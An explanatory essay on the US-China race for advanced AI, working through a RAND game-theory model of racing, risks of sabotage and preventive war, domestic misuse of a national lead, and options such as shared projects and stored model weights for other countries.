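Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has offered to stop pursuing a lead. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Earlier that week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule. Trump and Xi expect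 to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Is a democratic lead safer than parity?

Many supporters of a national lead think someone will dominate, so they focus on who it will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a dictator with superintelligent AI could watch every citizen, police them with robots and perhaps never lose power. A democratic leader would at least start with elections, courts and a free press. He also thought a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead, block its adversaries' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that support it.

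If dominance is unavoidable, there is a strong case for preferring that the dominant country be a democracy. The case is much weaker if several countries could stay close enough in AI capability to restrain one another, because trying to win could then create the dominance they all fear.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled when two countries would race:

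1. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risks. Neither sees the other's choice.
2. Exactly one country builds AGI first and gets a benefit *A*. The other gets *B*.
3. At equal speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.
4. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* from the greater risk of catastrophe.

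Accelerating against a slow rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds *c*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both race. If it is less than *c*, both can stay slow, but both will still race if each expects the other to.

For example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so a country that accelerates against a slow rival gains 16 before subtracting *c*. If *c* is 10, both countries race and expect 50 each, though they would expect 60 each if neither raced. If *c* is 25, a country that accelerates against a slow rival expects only 51, so it prefers to stay slow and expect 60. But if mistrust leads both to race, they expect 35 each.

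Sharing the gains can help here too. If the loser's benefit, *B*, rises from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating falls from 16 to 8, and a cost of 10 is enough to make restraint stable. But someone who thinks a democratic lead is necessary because a Chinese victory would be a disaster will set *B* very low, which makes racing look much more attractive and the race harder to stop.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. A country can then threaten to race permanently if its rival speeds up. Suppose *c* is 10 and ordinary AI brings each country 2 a round if both stay slow and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 3. The threat keeps both slow if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but fails if the chance is 80%. The threat also works only if countries can detect cheating, so the best time to set up inspections is well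 before either is close to AGI.

The model assumes that governments steer their companies and that both governments see the same risks. It also assumes that neither starts ahead, so it can't directly compare a lead with parity. But changing the starting odds suggests how a lead might help. If hurrying raised the leader's chance of winning only from 95% to 98%, the leader would gain just 2.4, far less than a cost of 10. If hurrying raised the laggard's chance only from 5% to 10%, the laggard would gain 4, so it would have little reason to hurry either.

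The laggard does, however, have an option that the model leaves out. It could attack the leader's project.

### Could a lead provoke sabotage or war?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country racing for superintelligence risks being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of its own AI. States have sometimes fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it would be extremely dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centres. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself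 rapidly.

Covert sabotage seems more likely than an open attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could deter any country from trying to dominate. Sabotage would be a violent way to reduce success variance, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would disable a well-defended project. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that the victim might not know who was responsible, which makes it harder to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

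The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that even AGI could destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off the internet, and the attacker could never test the whole operation in advance. If he is right, an American lead over China might bring enormous wealth and influence without complete military dominance. But Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe. A country could strike first simply because it wrongly believed the other side was about to neutralise its missiles.

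Sarah Kreps, another contributor, argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time is a long period when neither side knows what the other can do. This is a good argument for transparency but a weaker one for speed, because racing countries have good reasons to hide their progress, and Miles Brundage, also a contributor, warns that competitive pressure leads developers to cut corners.

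The case for an American lead also depends on how determined China is to win. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, a declared American race could provoke China into competing, but if they are wrong, the United States could lose its lead by holding back alone. Inspections would help avoid both mistakes, because each country could decide to slow down based on evidence of what the other is doing instead of having to trust it.

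### Could the leading country become the danger?

A democratic country can also dominate others, and its government can misuse a lead in AI. Nuclear deterrence does little to protect countries without nuclear weapons or powerful allies, and it does not protect citizens whose own leaders control the AI. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also be powerful enough for the winning country's leaders to undermine democracy at home.

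The quality of the safeguards matters at least as much as the type of government. A democracy that relies on its president's good judgement gives much weaker protection than one whose law divides control of the strongest systems. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Trump thought a smart president was enough to rein in AI. A future president could use powers that Congress gave to a predecessor it trusted.

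A national lead would be easier to justify if the leading government accepted limits before it won. It could let allied inspectors check how it uses its best systems, or give its legislature and courts the power to shut them down. Current American policy is to pursue the lead without these limits.

### What could other countries do?

Countries without a frontier developer have good reason to worry about dominance by either superpower. They could build a rival together or try to guarantee their access to models developed elsewhere.

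Airbus is an encouraging example of a shared project. France and West Germany founded it in 1970, other European countries joined, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. But 33 years is much too long to take to catch up in AI. Money would also be a problem. If five countries each contributed $10 billion a year, their project would have little more than a quarter of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each plan to invest, on average, in 2026.

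Such a project could aim to stay within a year of the leaders, as Chinese developers have done with far less compute than their American rivals. That might stop a foreign supplier from dictating terms, but it probably wouldn't restrain a leader whose AI was improving very quickly.

It would probably also depend on American chips. Under the November rule, a foreign data centre can need new American approval for chips it already owns if it starts serving a restricted customer, according to National Law Review. Companies also now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than a Malaysian one to equip a data centre in Malaysia,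 which could strengthen the firms that already lead.

Guaranteed access would be cheaper. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply is cut off for political reasons. Similarly, a developer could store a copy of its model's weights in a customer country, which could run the model if the developer or its government withdrew the service. But the best open-weight models trail the leaders by only roughly three to eight months, so a stored copy older than that might be no better than a model anyone could download. The developer would have to update the copy at every major release, and each storage site would give thieves another target.

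Access of this kind lets a country keep its hospitals and businesses running during a dispute, but it does not narrow the capability gap if the leader keeps its strongest system for internal use. To narrow the gap, other countries would also need rights over the leader's behaviour, such as inspections or a say in how it uses internal models. Countries that have something the leader needs, such as the Netherlands with ASML's chipmaking machines, are in the best position to demand these rights, but they would have to do so while the leader still depends on them.
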